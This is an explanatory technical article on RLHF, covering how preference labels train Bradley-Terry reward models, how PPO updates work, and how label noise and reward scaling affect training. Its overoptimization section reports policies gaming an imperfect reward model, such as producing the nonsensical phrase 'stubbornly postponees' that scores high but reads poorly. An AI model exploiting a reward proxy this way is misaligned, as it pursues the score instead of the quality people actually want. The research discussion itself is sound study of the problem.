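# Noisy preference labels, reward scaling and the stability of PPO in reinforcement learning from human feedback

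## From pairwise comparisons to a PPO reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks in which a good answer is easier to recognise than to define, such as summarising a text. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to score any response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses receive higher scores. For most of the method's history, that algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO).

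People often disagree about which response is better, and PPO runs sometimes fail. The disagreement can cause these failures only if its effects persist through the several steps between one person's choice and an update of the language model.

### One post, two summaries, one label

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method at OpenAI to posts from the discussion site Reddit, where users often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They took a language model already trained to predict text and fine-tuned it on about 123,000 posts with the users' own summaries to produce the supervised model. One copy of it stays frozen as the reference model, and another becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning changes. They then collected comparisons from hired labelers (the published set holds 64,832),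 trained a reward model on them, and ran PPO against that reward model. People preferred the summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43%.

One of their posts comes from a 20-year-old with two jobs. She forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she has no shifts this week, and she asks how to redeem herself. Summary A, from a policy trained with human feedback, says she forgot to hand over the schedule, "and so I was not scheduled this week". Summary B, from a supervised model, includes the false claim "now I have been scheduled for the wrong week". On a seven-point scale for overall quality, A received a 5 and B a 3. Suppose a labeler sees the two side by side and picks A. That pick is a preference label, which is one person's choice of the better of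 two responses to the same prompt.

The data contain very little of the labeler's reasoning. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which rebuilt the pipeline with openly available models, lists the contents of a training record: the post with its title and forum, the two summaries, the models that wrote them, some bookkeeping, the choice, and sometimes a note or a confidence level. Reward model training uses only the post, the summaries and the choice.

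### From a label to a score

The reward model is a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. It learns through the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

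The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. The function σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, so that a gap of zero means even odds. If $y_w$ is the summary that the labeler chose and $y_l$ the other one, the loss for that label is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In an invented example, the reward model scores summary A at 0.6 and summary B at −0.2. The gap of 0.8 implies a 69% probability that a labeler picks A, and if the labeler does, the loss is 0.37. Training on this label widens the gap. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to B, here 0.31, so a label that the model already predicts with near certainty has little effect.

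The gap between two scores is therefore measured in log-odds, so a summary that scores 0.5 below another has odds of about 1 to 1.6 of being preferred to it. The scores have no natural zero, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the gaps. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero afterwards by shifting the scores so that the Reddit posters' own summaries averaged 0.

### The reward that PPO maximises

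PPO does not maximise the score alone. The full reward for a summary is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes summary y for post x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model writes it. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the reward penalizes that movement. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single way of writing and keeps its summaries close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. Their final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 18 at β = 0.05, so the penalty lowered its reward by 0.9 on average.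 That is about the size of the gap between summaries A and B. Rescaling the score without changing β shifts the balance between score and penalty.

The two parts of the reward arrive at different times. The probability of a summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so its logarithm is a sum, and the penalty splits into one small charge per token. The score does not split. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of his course on RLHF, writes the reward at token t as

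$$r_t = \begin{cases} r(x,y) - \beta\,\text{KL}_t & \text{at the final token} \\ -\beta\,\text{KL}_t & \text{at every other token}\end{cases}$$

where KL_t is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that token. Huang and colleagues print an example. Their reward model's output layer produces a number at every token of a summary that begins "Been with GF for 15" and ends "leave me alone?". The numbers start at −4.87, hover between about −4 and −7 for most of the printed tokens, climb to 0.24 at the question mark and reach 0.65 at the token that marks the end of the text. PPO receives the 0.65 and discards the rest.

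### What one PPO update does

A single number at the end does not show which of some thirty tokens earned it. PPO handles this with another network, the value function or critic. At step t the policy has in front of it a state $s_t$ (the post and the tokens so far) and produces an action $a_t$ (the next token). The value function V(s_t) predicts the reward still to come from that state. The advantage of a token is how much better things turned out than the value function predicted:

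$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Each δ is the value function's prediction error at one token. The factor γ discounts later rewards; Stiennon and colleagues set it to 1, so they applied no discount. The factor λ, 0.95 in their runs, sets how much weight later errors get. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that a low λ makes the advantage depend on the value function being accurate, while a high λ adds noise from individual outcomes.

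Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the policy is writing about the woman with two jobs and produces "not" after "and so I was". The policy gives this token a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.20, so the penalty is 0.05 × log 1.5, or 0.02. The value function predicted 0.2 before the token and predicts 0.5 after it. The surprise is −0.02 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.28, which is also the advantage if everything afterwards goes as predicted. Because the advantage is positive, PPO makes "not" more likely in this position.

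How much more likely is the business of the clipped objective, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The symbol θ stands for the policy's weights, 𝔼_t for the average over the tokens of a batch, and π_old for the policy that generated the batch. The ratio ρ_t starts at 1. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops growing once the probability of "not" passes 0.36, which is 1.2 times its old value, so further passes over the same batch gain nothing by raising it more. For a token with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower its probability ends at 0.8 times the old value. If an update moves a token's probability the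 wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the full loss still applies. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, where 0 is the score of a random policy. Those policies were tiny networks, so the scores are weak evidence about language models, but the need for some limit on the update is clear.

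Clipping restrains how much the policy changes from one batch to the next. Because π_old is updated to match the policy after every batch, small changes can still add up and take the policy far from the reference model. Only the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

PPO trains the value function alongside the policy by minimizing the squared difference between predicted and observed returns. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for the value function and initialized it with the reward model's weights. When the policy and value function share weights, early updates to the value function can damage what the policy learned before reinforcement learning.

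PPO with a learned reward has become less common since those experiments. Much current work trains on problems whose answers a program can check, which removes the need for a reward model, and much of it also drops the value function, or critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, samples several responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. According to *EVPO* (2026), GRPO is now the dominant method for training with program-checked rewards, and a critic is often unnecessary on single-turn tasks of this kind. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still describes PPO as the principal algorithm for RLHF itself. Checkable rewards also need a reference answer for every training prompt, as *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) points out, and a task such as summarizing a Reddit post has no single correct answer to check against.

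### Four failures under one name

Practitioners call a PPO run unstable when quite different things have happened to it.

The policy loss or value loss can jump by orders of magnitude or become NaN (an undefined number) when a batch produces an enormous gradient or the code divides by zero. This is the easiest failure to spot in a log and often the easiest to trace, since many of its causes are programming errors.

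Runaway KL means that the policy is diverging from the reference model too fast for the penalty to control. The losses may stay finite, but KL rises faster and faster instead of slowly, often with a large share of tokens reaching the clipping limit. Lambert treats more than half as a warning. In his illustrative figures, KL in a healthy run rises gradually from 0 to between 2 and 5, and a value above 10 indicates trouble. However, the final policies of Stiennon and colleagues had KL values of 14 and 18 and produced summaries that people liked, so the shape of the curve is a better guide than any fixed threshold.

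In a collapse, the policy repeats a phrase, breaks off in mid-sentence or gives nearly the same response to every prompt. When it repeats itself, its entropy, the spread of its next-token probabilities, drops towards zero. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports PPO runs in which the model suddenly refused to answer or left sentences unfinished. Responses became shorter, reward fell abruptly, and the critic's loss rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time. This timing does not establish that the critic caused the collapse, because an abrupt change in the policy would also raise the critic's loss by producing rewards that the critic had not been trained to predict.

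Exploding losses, runaway KL and collapse are all forms of training divergence, in which the run does not settle. In overoptimization, by contrast, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the text, as people judge it, falls. Stiennon and colleagues produced it deliberately by training policies against an earlier reward model at a range of KL coefficients and asking labelers to compare the resulting summaries with those the Reddit posters had written. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with more, even as the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. Under the heaviest optimization, a post about wanting to learn gymnastics became "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and the phrase "stubbornly postponees" also appeared in summaries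 of posts about a broken fridge and a job search.

Such a run can look smooth because an ordinary log contains no fresh human judgements. It records the reward model's score, the value function's error, the KL and the share of clipped tokens. When the policy finds a phrasing that the reward model overrates, the score goes up, the value function's predictions rise to match, the advantages shrink back towards zero and the updates stay small. PPO is working correctly, but the reward it is maximising no longer tracks quality. There may be indirect signs, such as responses that grow steadily longer, and the gymnastics policy's KL of 250 was an obvious one. But quality starts to fall well before the KL gets that high, and someone has to read the summaries to notice because the log doesn't show when the decline begins.

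### Why labels contradict one another

Labels are inconsistent when they contradict each other on the same pair or on similar pairs. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and their disagreements have more than one explanation.

Some disagreement between labelers comes from mistakes, such as skimming the post, misreading an instruction or clicking the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for this kind of disagreement, which better instructions or a second look can generally fix, and separates it from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience.

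Disagreements that come from real differences of taste persist when labelers look again. The instructions for the Reddit task listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in order of weight, but gave labelers no hard and fast rules for trading one against another. Two careful people can follow these instructions and choose differently every time. Such differences may well account for the larger share of disagreement in general. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the disagreements in human-labeled preference datasets into ten categories and traced most of them to causes such as underspecified tasks and response style, contrary to the common assumption that disagreement is simple noise.

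In other pairs, neither summary is clearly better. Stiennon and colleagues print a randomly chosen comparison about a pet owner whose fleas resist everything except a drug named Comfortis. One summary lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to, and the other begins with the claim that nothing has worked. Both get the central fact wrong and both include a request for advice, so a labeler's choice between them is close to random.

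These cases call for different treatment, but they are mostly indistinguishable in the training data. Most pairs have only one label, so contradictions usually appear between similar pairs rather than within a single pair. Labelers did rate their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use these ratings, so a near-guess counts as much as a firm choice. Label noise is usually measured as the share of labels that differ from the choice taken as correct. This works well for slips, but for differences of taste, someone must first decide whose taste is correct. Experiments that flip labels at random imitate only the slips.

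## What contradictory labels do to a reward model: one disputed pair of summaries

Stiennon and colleagues print one pair of summaries that seven labelers compared. The original post is by a woman who is planning her wedding and has to look at dresses on Friday. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid that trying on dresses will make her cry about it in front of her future mother-in-law, who is coming to help. She can also hardly ever get her bridal party together to plan anything. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. Summary B mentions only her fear that she will "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

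Both choices are easy to defend. A covers more of the post, but it says the woman doubts whether to try on dresses, which she never says. B is accurate but leaves out most of her troubles. Stiennon and colleagues picked this pair from ten disputed ones because it shows the trade-off well, so it is a sharper case than most. They print no reward model scores beside it, but we can work out by hand which score gap the Bradley-Terry loss favours for each set of labels.

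### Seven labels and one label

Write Δ for the reward gap, the score of A minus the score of B. The average loss over all seven labels, and its slope, are

$$L_7(\Delta) = -\tfrac{4}{7}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{3}{7}\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL_7}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{4}{7}$$

The slope is zero where σ(Δ) = 4/7, a gap of ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Beyond that point, widening the gap raises the loss on the three labels for B by more than it lowers the loss on the four for A. A reward model that fits the seven labels as well as possible scores A slightly higher and predicts that 57% of labelers will choose it. Its loss is 0.68, barely below the 0.69 of a model that scores the two summaries equally, and no further training on these labels can reduce it.

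Most pairs in the dataset have only one label, however. If that one label favours A, the loss and its slope become

$$L_1(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL_1}{d\Delta} = -\sigma(-\Delta) = -\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

This slope is negative at every gap, so the loss has no minimum.

| Reward gap | Loss, one label for A | Slope | Average loss, all seven labels | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
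| 0 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| 0.29 | 0.56 | −0.43 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | 0.74 | +0.16 |
| 2 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0.98 | +0.31 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 2.15 | +0.42 |

A gap of 5 means odds of 148 to 1 in favour of A, although three out of seven people preferred B. If the single label had come from one of those three, training would have produced an equally large gap in favour of B.

The slope flattens quickly, so the gap grows slowly. If the gap could move freely and training followed the slope in tiny steps, the time needed to reach a gap of Δ would be proportional to Δ + e^Δ − 1, which is 152 for a gap of 5 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. The gap on a singly labeled pair therefore depends on how long training lasted and what limited the gap's growth. For example, adding a penalty of 0.005Δ² to the loss would stop the gap at about 3.4. Stiennon and colleagues made a single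 pass over the data with a learning rate that fell during training, which limits the growth in much the same way.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Slips have a different effect when there are plenty of labels. Let p be the probability that a careful labeler prefers A, and let ε be the flip rate, the chance that the recorded label is the opposite of the labeler's real choice. The probability that a recorded label favours A is then

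$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

With unlimited labels, the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = q, which gives a gap Δ of ln(q/(1−q)). If 95% of careful labelers agree on a pair and no labels are flipped, the gap is ln 19, or 2.94. Flipping 25% of the labels at random lowers q to 0.725 and the gap to 0.97, about a third of its size without flips.

Small gaps shrink less than large ones. At the same flip rate, a pair with p = 0.6 goes from a gap of 0.41 to one of 0.20, while a pair with p = 0.99 goes from 4.60 to 1.07. Even for a unanimous pair, the gap can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10. The better summary stays ahead in every pair as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

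A reward model that gives each summary a single score can't reproduce all of these shrunken gaps exactly. Suppose the true scores of three summaries are 1.5 apart, so the first leads the third by 3. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels shrinks each gap of 1.5 to 0.66 and the gap of 3 to 0.98, but two gaps of 0.66 add up to 1.32. The model's scores are therefore a compromise that is slightly wrong about every pair, even with unlimited data.

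If the KL coefficient β stays the same, smaller gaps between scores give the KL penalty more relative weight. On this arithmetic alone, random label noise should keep the policy closer to the reference model, not cause runaway KL.

### Errors that lean one way

The formula for q assumes that every label has the same chance of flipping. Suppose instead that a quarter of the labelers skim the post and always choose the fuller summary. On a pair where only 40% of careful readers prefer the fuller summary, that summary gets a share of 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.55 of the labels. The gap comes out at +0.20 instead of −0.41. Random flips at a rate of 25% would have given −0.20, which is too small but has the right sign.

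Collecting more labels from the same people makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. Agreement rates may not reveal the problem, because the skimmers always agree with one another. PPO would then produce fuller but less accurate summaries, a result of overoptimization rather than training divergence.

### How the same labels can do both

The calculation for random flips assumed unlimited labels for each pair, while the unbounded gap came from a pair with a single label. A real dataset lies between these cases because most pairs have one label but many pairs resemble each other.

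Suppose there are 1,000 pairs like the wedding-dress one, each with a fuller summary that contains a small error and a thinner one that is accurate. Each pair has one label, which favours the fuller summary in 571 cases. Early in training, the network lowers its loss fastest by learning what the pairs have in common, because there the gradients from different pairs add up. The scores of the fuller summaries rise until they typically exceed those of the thinner ones by 0.29. At that gap, the 571 labels push it up (3/7 each) as strongly as the other 429 push it down (4/7 each), with both totals about 245.

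The two totals cancel, but each pair still has a gradient of 0.43 or 0.57. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by using anything that distinguishes one pair from the rest, such as an odd word or a name in the post. The model then memorises the labels, widening the gap in favour of the fuller summary in 571 pairs and the accurate one in 429. Mislabelled pairs contribute disproportionately to this memorisation. When flipping 25% of the labels has reduced the typical gap to 0.97, a label that contradicts the majority has a gradient of 0.73, compared with 0.28 for one that agrees.

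The policy writes new summaries during PPO, so the gaps that the reward model memorised matter only if they affect its scores for those summaries. On a new pair of this kind, the reward model would give the shared gap of 0.29 plus whatever its memorised details happen to add. For example, if an odd word appeared in the preferred summary of one training pair, it can raise the score of a new summary in which it is unrelated to quality.

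### An offset that the labels can't settle

Contradictory or not, labels compare only summaries of the same post. Take any function f of the post alone and add it to every score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r'(x,y_A) - r'(x,y_B) = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)$$

Adding the same constant to the score of every summary of a post changes neither the gaps between those scores nor the loss. Scores of 7.4 and 7.11 for the two wedding-dress summaries would fit the labels as well as 0.4 and 0.11. A wedding-dress summary that scores 7.4 is therefore not necessarily better than a summary of the flea post that scores 2.

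Setting the average score of the Reddit users' summaries to 0, as Stiennon and colleagues did, fixes only one constant for the whole dataset. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, describes the same step but sets the average score of answers written by labelers to 0. Neither shift removes differences in offset between posts. Those differences depend on the network's starting weights and on the features it uses for many posts at once.

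In principle the offset doesn't affect the best policy, because it raises the reward of every possible summary of a post by the same amount. But the value function has to learn the offset, and until it does, every token in a summary of a high-offset post gets too large an advantage. The offset also affects reward scaling that divides by the spread of raw scores across a batch, because that spread includes differences between posts as well as differences in quality.

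### Memorisation in a toy problem

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reproduces the unbounded gap in a problem with three options and no text. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, the other two have a true reward of 0, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. The label for that single comparison favours option 1 with probability 0.73 and option 3 with probability 0.27. Either way, minimising the loss puts an infinite gap between their scores. In 27% of cases, option 3 scores infinitely higher than option 1, so a policy that maximises the learned reward picks option 3 and gets a true reward of 0.

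They also showed why stopping early helps. After one gradient step from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, option 1 would typically have some 460 more wins than losses. Option 3 would have at most one more win than losses, so option 1 ranks first even if it lost its only comparison with option 3. But the scores at that stage are far from accurate. With its lucky win, option 3 ranks well above option 2, which has the same true reward but has lost hundreds of comparisons.

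The example cannot support Zhu and colleagues' claim that the loss's behaviour on such lopsided data is the root cause of both overfitting and overoptimization. Each option in the example has its own score, whereas a neural network's scores share weights, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of others. Zhu and colleagues concede in their conclusion that bias in the preference data may also contribute.

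### Memorisation in real reward models

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each response appeared in as many as eight separate updates, so one pass over the comparisons amounted to several passes over the text. Comparisons taken from a single ranking are also always consistent with each other. One person's ranking of nine responses therefore produces 36 labels without any of the opposing labels that keep the reward gap at 0.29 when seven people judge one pair.

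The remedy was to process all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element and divide their total loss by the number of comparisons. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, this stopped the overfitting and considerably improved validation accuracy and loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, adds that without the division, prompts with more responses would count for more because they generate more pairs. The labels did not change, so much of the overfitting came from how the training code presented them.

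In the same work, the researchers used reward models with 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training at 175 billion "could be unstable", which made the larger model less suitable as PPO's value function. This instability arose before PPO began, and the researchers don't link it to disagreement between labelers. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the team went on to use the 6-billion-parameter models trained on their rankings, so disagreement at that level was evidently not enough to make a reward model unstable.

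A reward model can also disagree with its labels after an ordinary training run. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same public dataset of dialogues from Anthropic. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged this gap over the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means the models on average preferred the response that the label had rejected. In one example, a user wants help with a running routine and both responses ask what kind, and the average gap was 0.0027. In another, a user asks for a singer's home address and one response refuses while the other supplies it, and the average gap was 9.16. The hard label on the first pair could have produced a large gap, but training on other pairs evidently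 kept it near zero.

### Softening the labels

If a lone label drives the gap without limit, an obvious fix is to treat it as less than certain. Label smoothing does this with one number, α:

$$L_{\text{LS}}(\Delta) = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \alpha\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Here Δ is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is now lowest at a finite gap, ln((1−α)/α), which is 2.20 for α = 0.1. The formula also gives the average loss when a label flips with probability α. Smoothing therefore deliberately shrinks the gap as random label noise would, but without randomly flipping any labels.

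Wang and colleagues tried soft labels on the tenth of their data with the widest average gaps. With ordinary labels, the training loss fell rapidly to zero, which requires very large gaps. They concluded that the model was learning surface patterns. With soft labels, the loss stayed above zero and the model did much better on validation data.

Smoothing with a fixed α treats disputed and clear pairs alike. At α = 0.1, a single label on the wedding-dress pair still gives a target gap of 2.20, more than seven times the 0.29 that fits all seven labels. The refusal to give out a home address gets the same target.

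The method that Zhu and colleagues propose, iterative data smoothing, adjusts each label separately. After every pass over the data, it moves the label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

$$y_{t+1} = (1-\beta_y)\,y_t + \beta_y\,\sigma(\Delta_{t+1})$$

A label for A starts at y = 1 and moves toward the model's prediction at a rate β_y, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Suppose that after one pass the model gives the wedding-dress pair a gap of 0.2, which is a 55% chance for A. With the paper's setting of β_y = 0.7, the label drops to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.55, or 0.685, and the gap that best fits this label is about 0.78. If two options are often compared in the data, their scores move faster than the labels, and the gap between them settles near its true value. The labels soften first when comparisons are scarce, and the scores stay close to where they started.

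To test this, they used an existing 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and had it generate the labels for Anthropic's dialogues. Reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes with the ordinary loss, but with iterative smoothing their test loss kept falling. A small policy trained with PPO against the ordinary reward model lost gold reward after a few thousand steps, even though they had chosen the reward-model checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. Against the smoothed reward model, the policy's gold reward kept rising. On the TL;DR comparisons, the two reward models differed much less in loss and accuracy, but the policies still differed clearly. These runs show overoptimization, and the simulated labels contain only the random disagreement that the Bradley-Terry formula produces.

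Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, their method settles only when it gives everything the same score. If it runs long enough, it erases good preferences along with bad ones, so it still depends on the right step sizes and on stopping in time.

### Gaps on pairs that divide people

An ideal reward model would leave only a small gap between its scores for two responses when people are likely to disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether real reward models do this, using two datasets with several labels per pair. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair, and they disagreed on about 39% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response, and they disagreed on 24% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, once on the majority label for each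 pair and once on every individual label. They then recorded, for held-out pairs, the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher. A probability of 0.5 would mean there was no gap between the scores.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
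| Most people called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| People were split | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Split, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the models favoured one response as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed, and most strongly when people had strong opposing preferences. On HelpSteer2, the models' preference was only slightly weaker when people disagreed. The models distinguished ties from other pairs to some extent, so the problem is specific to disagreement.

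Part of the decisiveness comes from majority voting, which would reduce the seven votes on the wedding-dress pair to a single label for A and discard the three dissenting votes. If 57% of people prefer the fuller summary in every pair of this kind, a majority of seven will favour it in 65% of pairs, and the gap that best fits those majority labels is 0.63 instead of 0.29. Training on all the labels removes this inflation, and the probabilities fell as expected. But they fell by about the same amount for agreed and disputed pairs, so the size of the gap still could not be used to tell them apart.

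Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, since none of these pairs was in the training data. The models may be unable to predict when people will disagree. In one pair that divided people, both answers are about gold and silver necklaces, but one is 356 words long and the other is 53. If longer answers win more often on average, a reward model will score the long one well above the short one, whether or not readers disagree about this pair.

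A language model that judges pairs directly behaves similarly. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the disputed pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones.

A trained reward model is a fixed function that gives the same summary of the same post the same score every time, so this disagreement doesn't reach PPO as random variation in the reward. If fixing a plain error and taking one side of a disputed question raise the score by the same amount, PPO reinforces both equally. The policy may end up serving only the majority, but a steady reward for doing so is no particular reason for the run to diverge.

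A different reward model design can recover some information about disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each response, and used both to identify pairs that people would disagree about. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.615 on MultiPref, compared with 0.438 for the difference between the two rewards from an ordinary model trained on all the labels. The new model also predicted people's choices slightly better, at 66.4% compared with 64.8%.

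## What reward scaling does to PPO: runs with and without it

In the earlier calculation, flipping a quarter of the labels at random shrank one reward gap from 2.94 to 0.97, roughly the effect of dividing the rewards by three. Engineers also scale rewards deliberately to try to make PPO more stable, but the published evidence conflicts. PPO needed reward scaling to do well on simulated robots, but runs with a 7-billion-parameter language model looked much the same with and without it.

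### Six operations

Papers and code libraries use "reward normalisation" for several different things.

| Operation | Formula | Effect on the gaps between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | $r' = r - b$ | None |
| Scaling by a fixed number | $r' = c\,r$ | Multiplies every gap by c |
| Scaling by a running standard deviation | $r'_t = r_t/\text{std}(S_1,\dots,S_t)$, where $S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + r_t$ | Divides gaps by a number that changes during training |
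| Whitening per batch | $r' = (r-\mu_B)/s_B$ | Divides gaps by the spread of the current batch |
| Clipping | $r' = \min(\max(r,-\kappa),\kappa)$ | Erases differences beyond ±κ |
| Advantage normalisation | $\hat A' = (\hat A-\mu_A)/s_A$ | Acts later, on advantages instead of scores |

Here μ_B and s_B are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in a batch, and μ_A and s_A are those of the advantages. The engineer picks b, c and κ.

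Subtracting a constant b from the reward is safer for text than for simulated robots. A summary gets one score at its end, so the subtraction lowers every summary's total by b, whatever its length. A simulated walker earns a reward at every step until it falls over. If the subtraction makes those rewards negative, falling immediately gives the highest total. This may be why the standard PPO code described in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) divides rewards by the running standard deviation without subtracting the mean.

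The effect also depends on whether the code scales the reward before or after subtracting the KL penalty. Whitening the score first changes the balance between the score and the penalty, whereas normalising the total after the subtraction preserves it.

Some code rescales rewards without an explicit step for it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined several popular open-source implementations of PPO for language models and found that all of them divide the loss by response length, which is not part of the PPO objective. As a result, each token in a bad 200-token response is penalized a quarter as much as each token in an equally bad 50-token response.

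### Multiplying the score by ten

For a single post x, PPO with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy has a closed form. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the optimum. If we multiply the score by c, the exponent becomes cr/β, which is the same as r divided by β/c. The optimal policy is therefore the one that the original scores would give with a KL coefficient of β/c. The objective itself splits the same way:

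$$c\,r - \beta\,\text{KL} = c\left(r - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\text{KL}\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets changes the size of every reward. The one inside changes what PPO is trying to achieve.

The invented scores for the two-jobs post were 0.6 for summary A and −0.2 for summary B. If the reference model writes each summary half the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes A 69% of the time, which is also the share of labelers predicted by the reward model to prefer A. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the policy's share to 99.97%. At the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the optimum is extreme even without scaling, because the odds of A grow by a factor of e^16, or almost nine million. Real runs stop far short of this optimum, so in practice c affects how strongly the reward pulls the policy and how far the policy moves before training ends.

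| | c = 1, β = 0.05 | c = 10, β = 0.05 | c = 10, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |
| Penalty at a KL of 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Extra KL that would cancel the gap | 16 | 160 | 16 |
| KL coefficient in the original units | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Squared error on A, if the value function predicts 0 | 0.36 | 36 | 36 |

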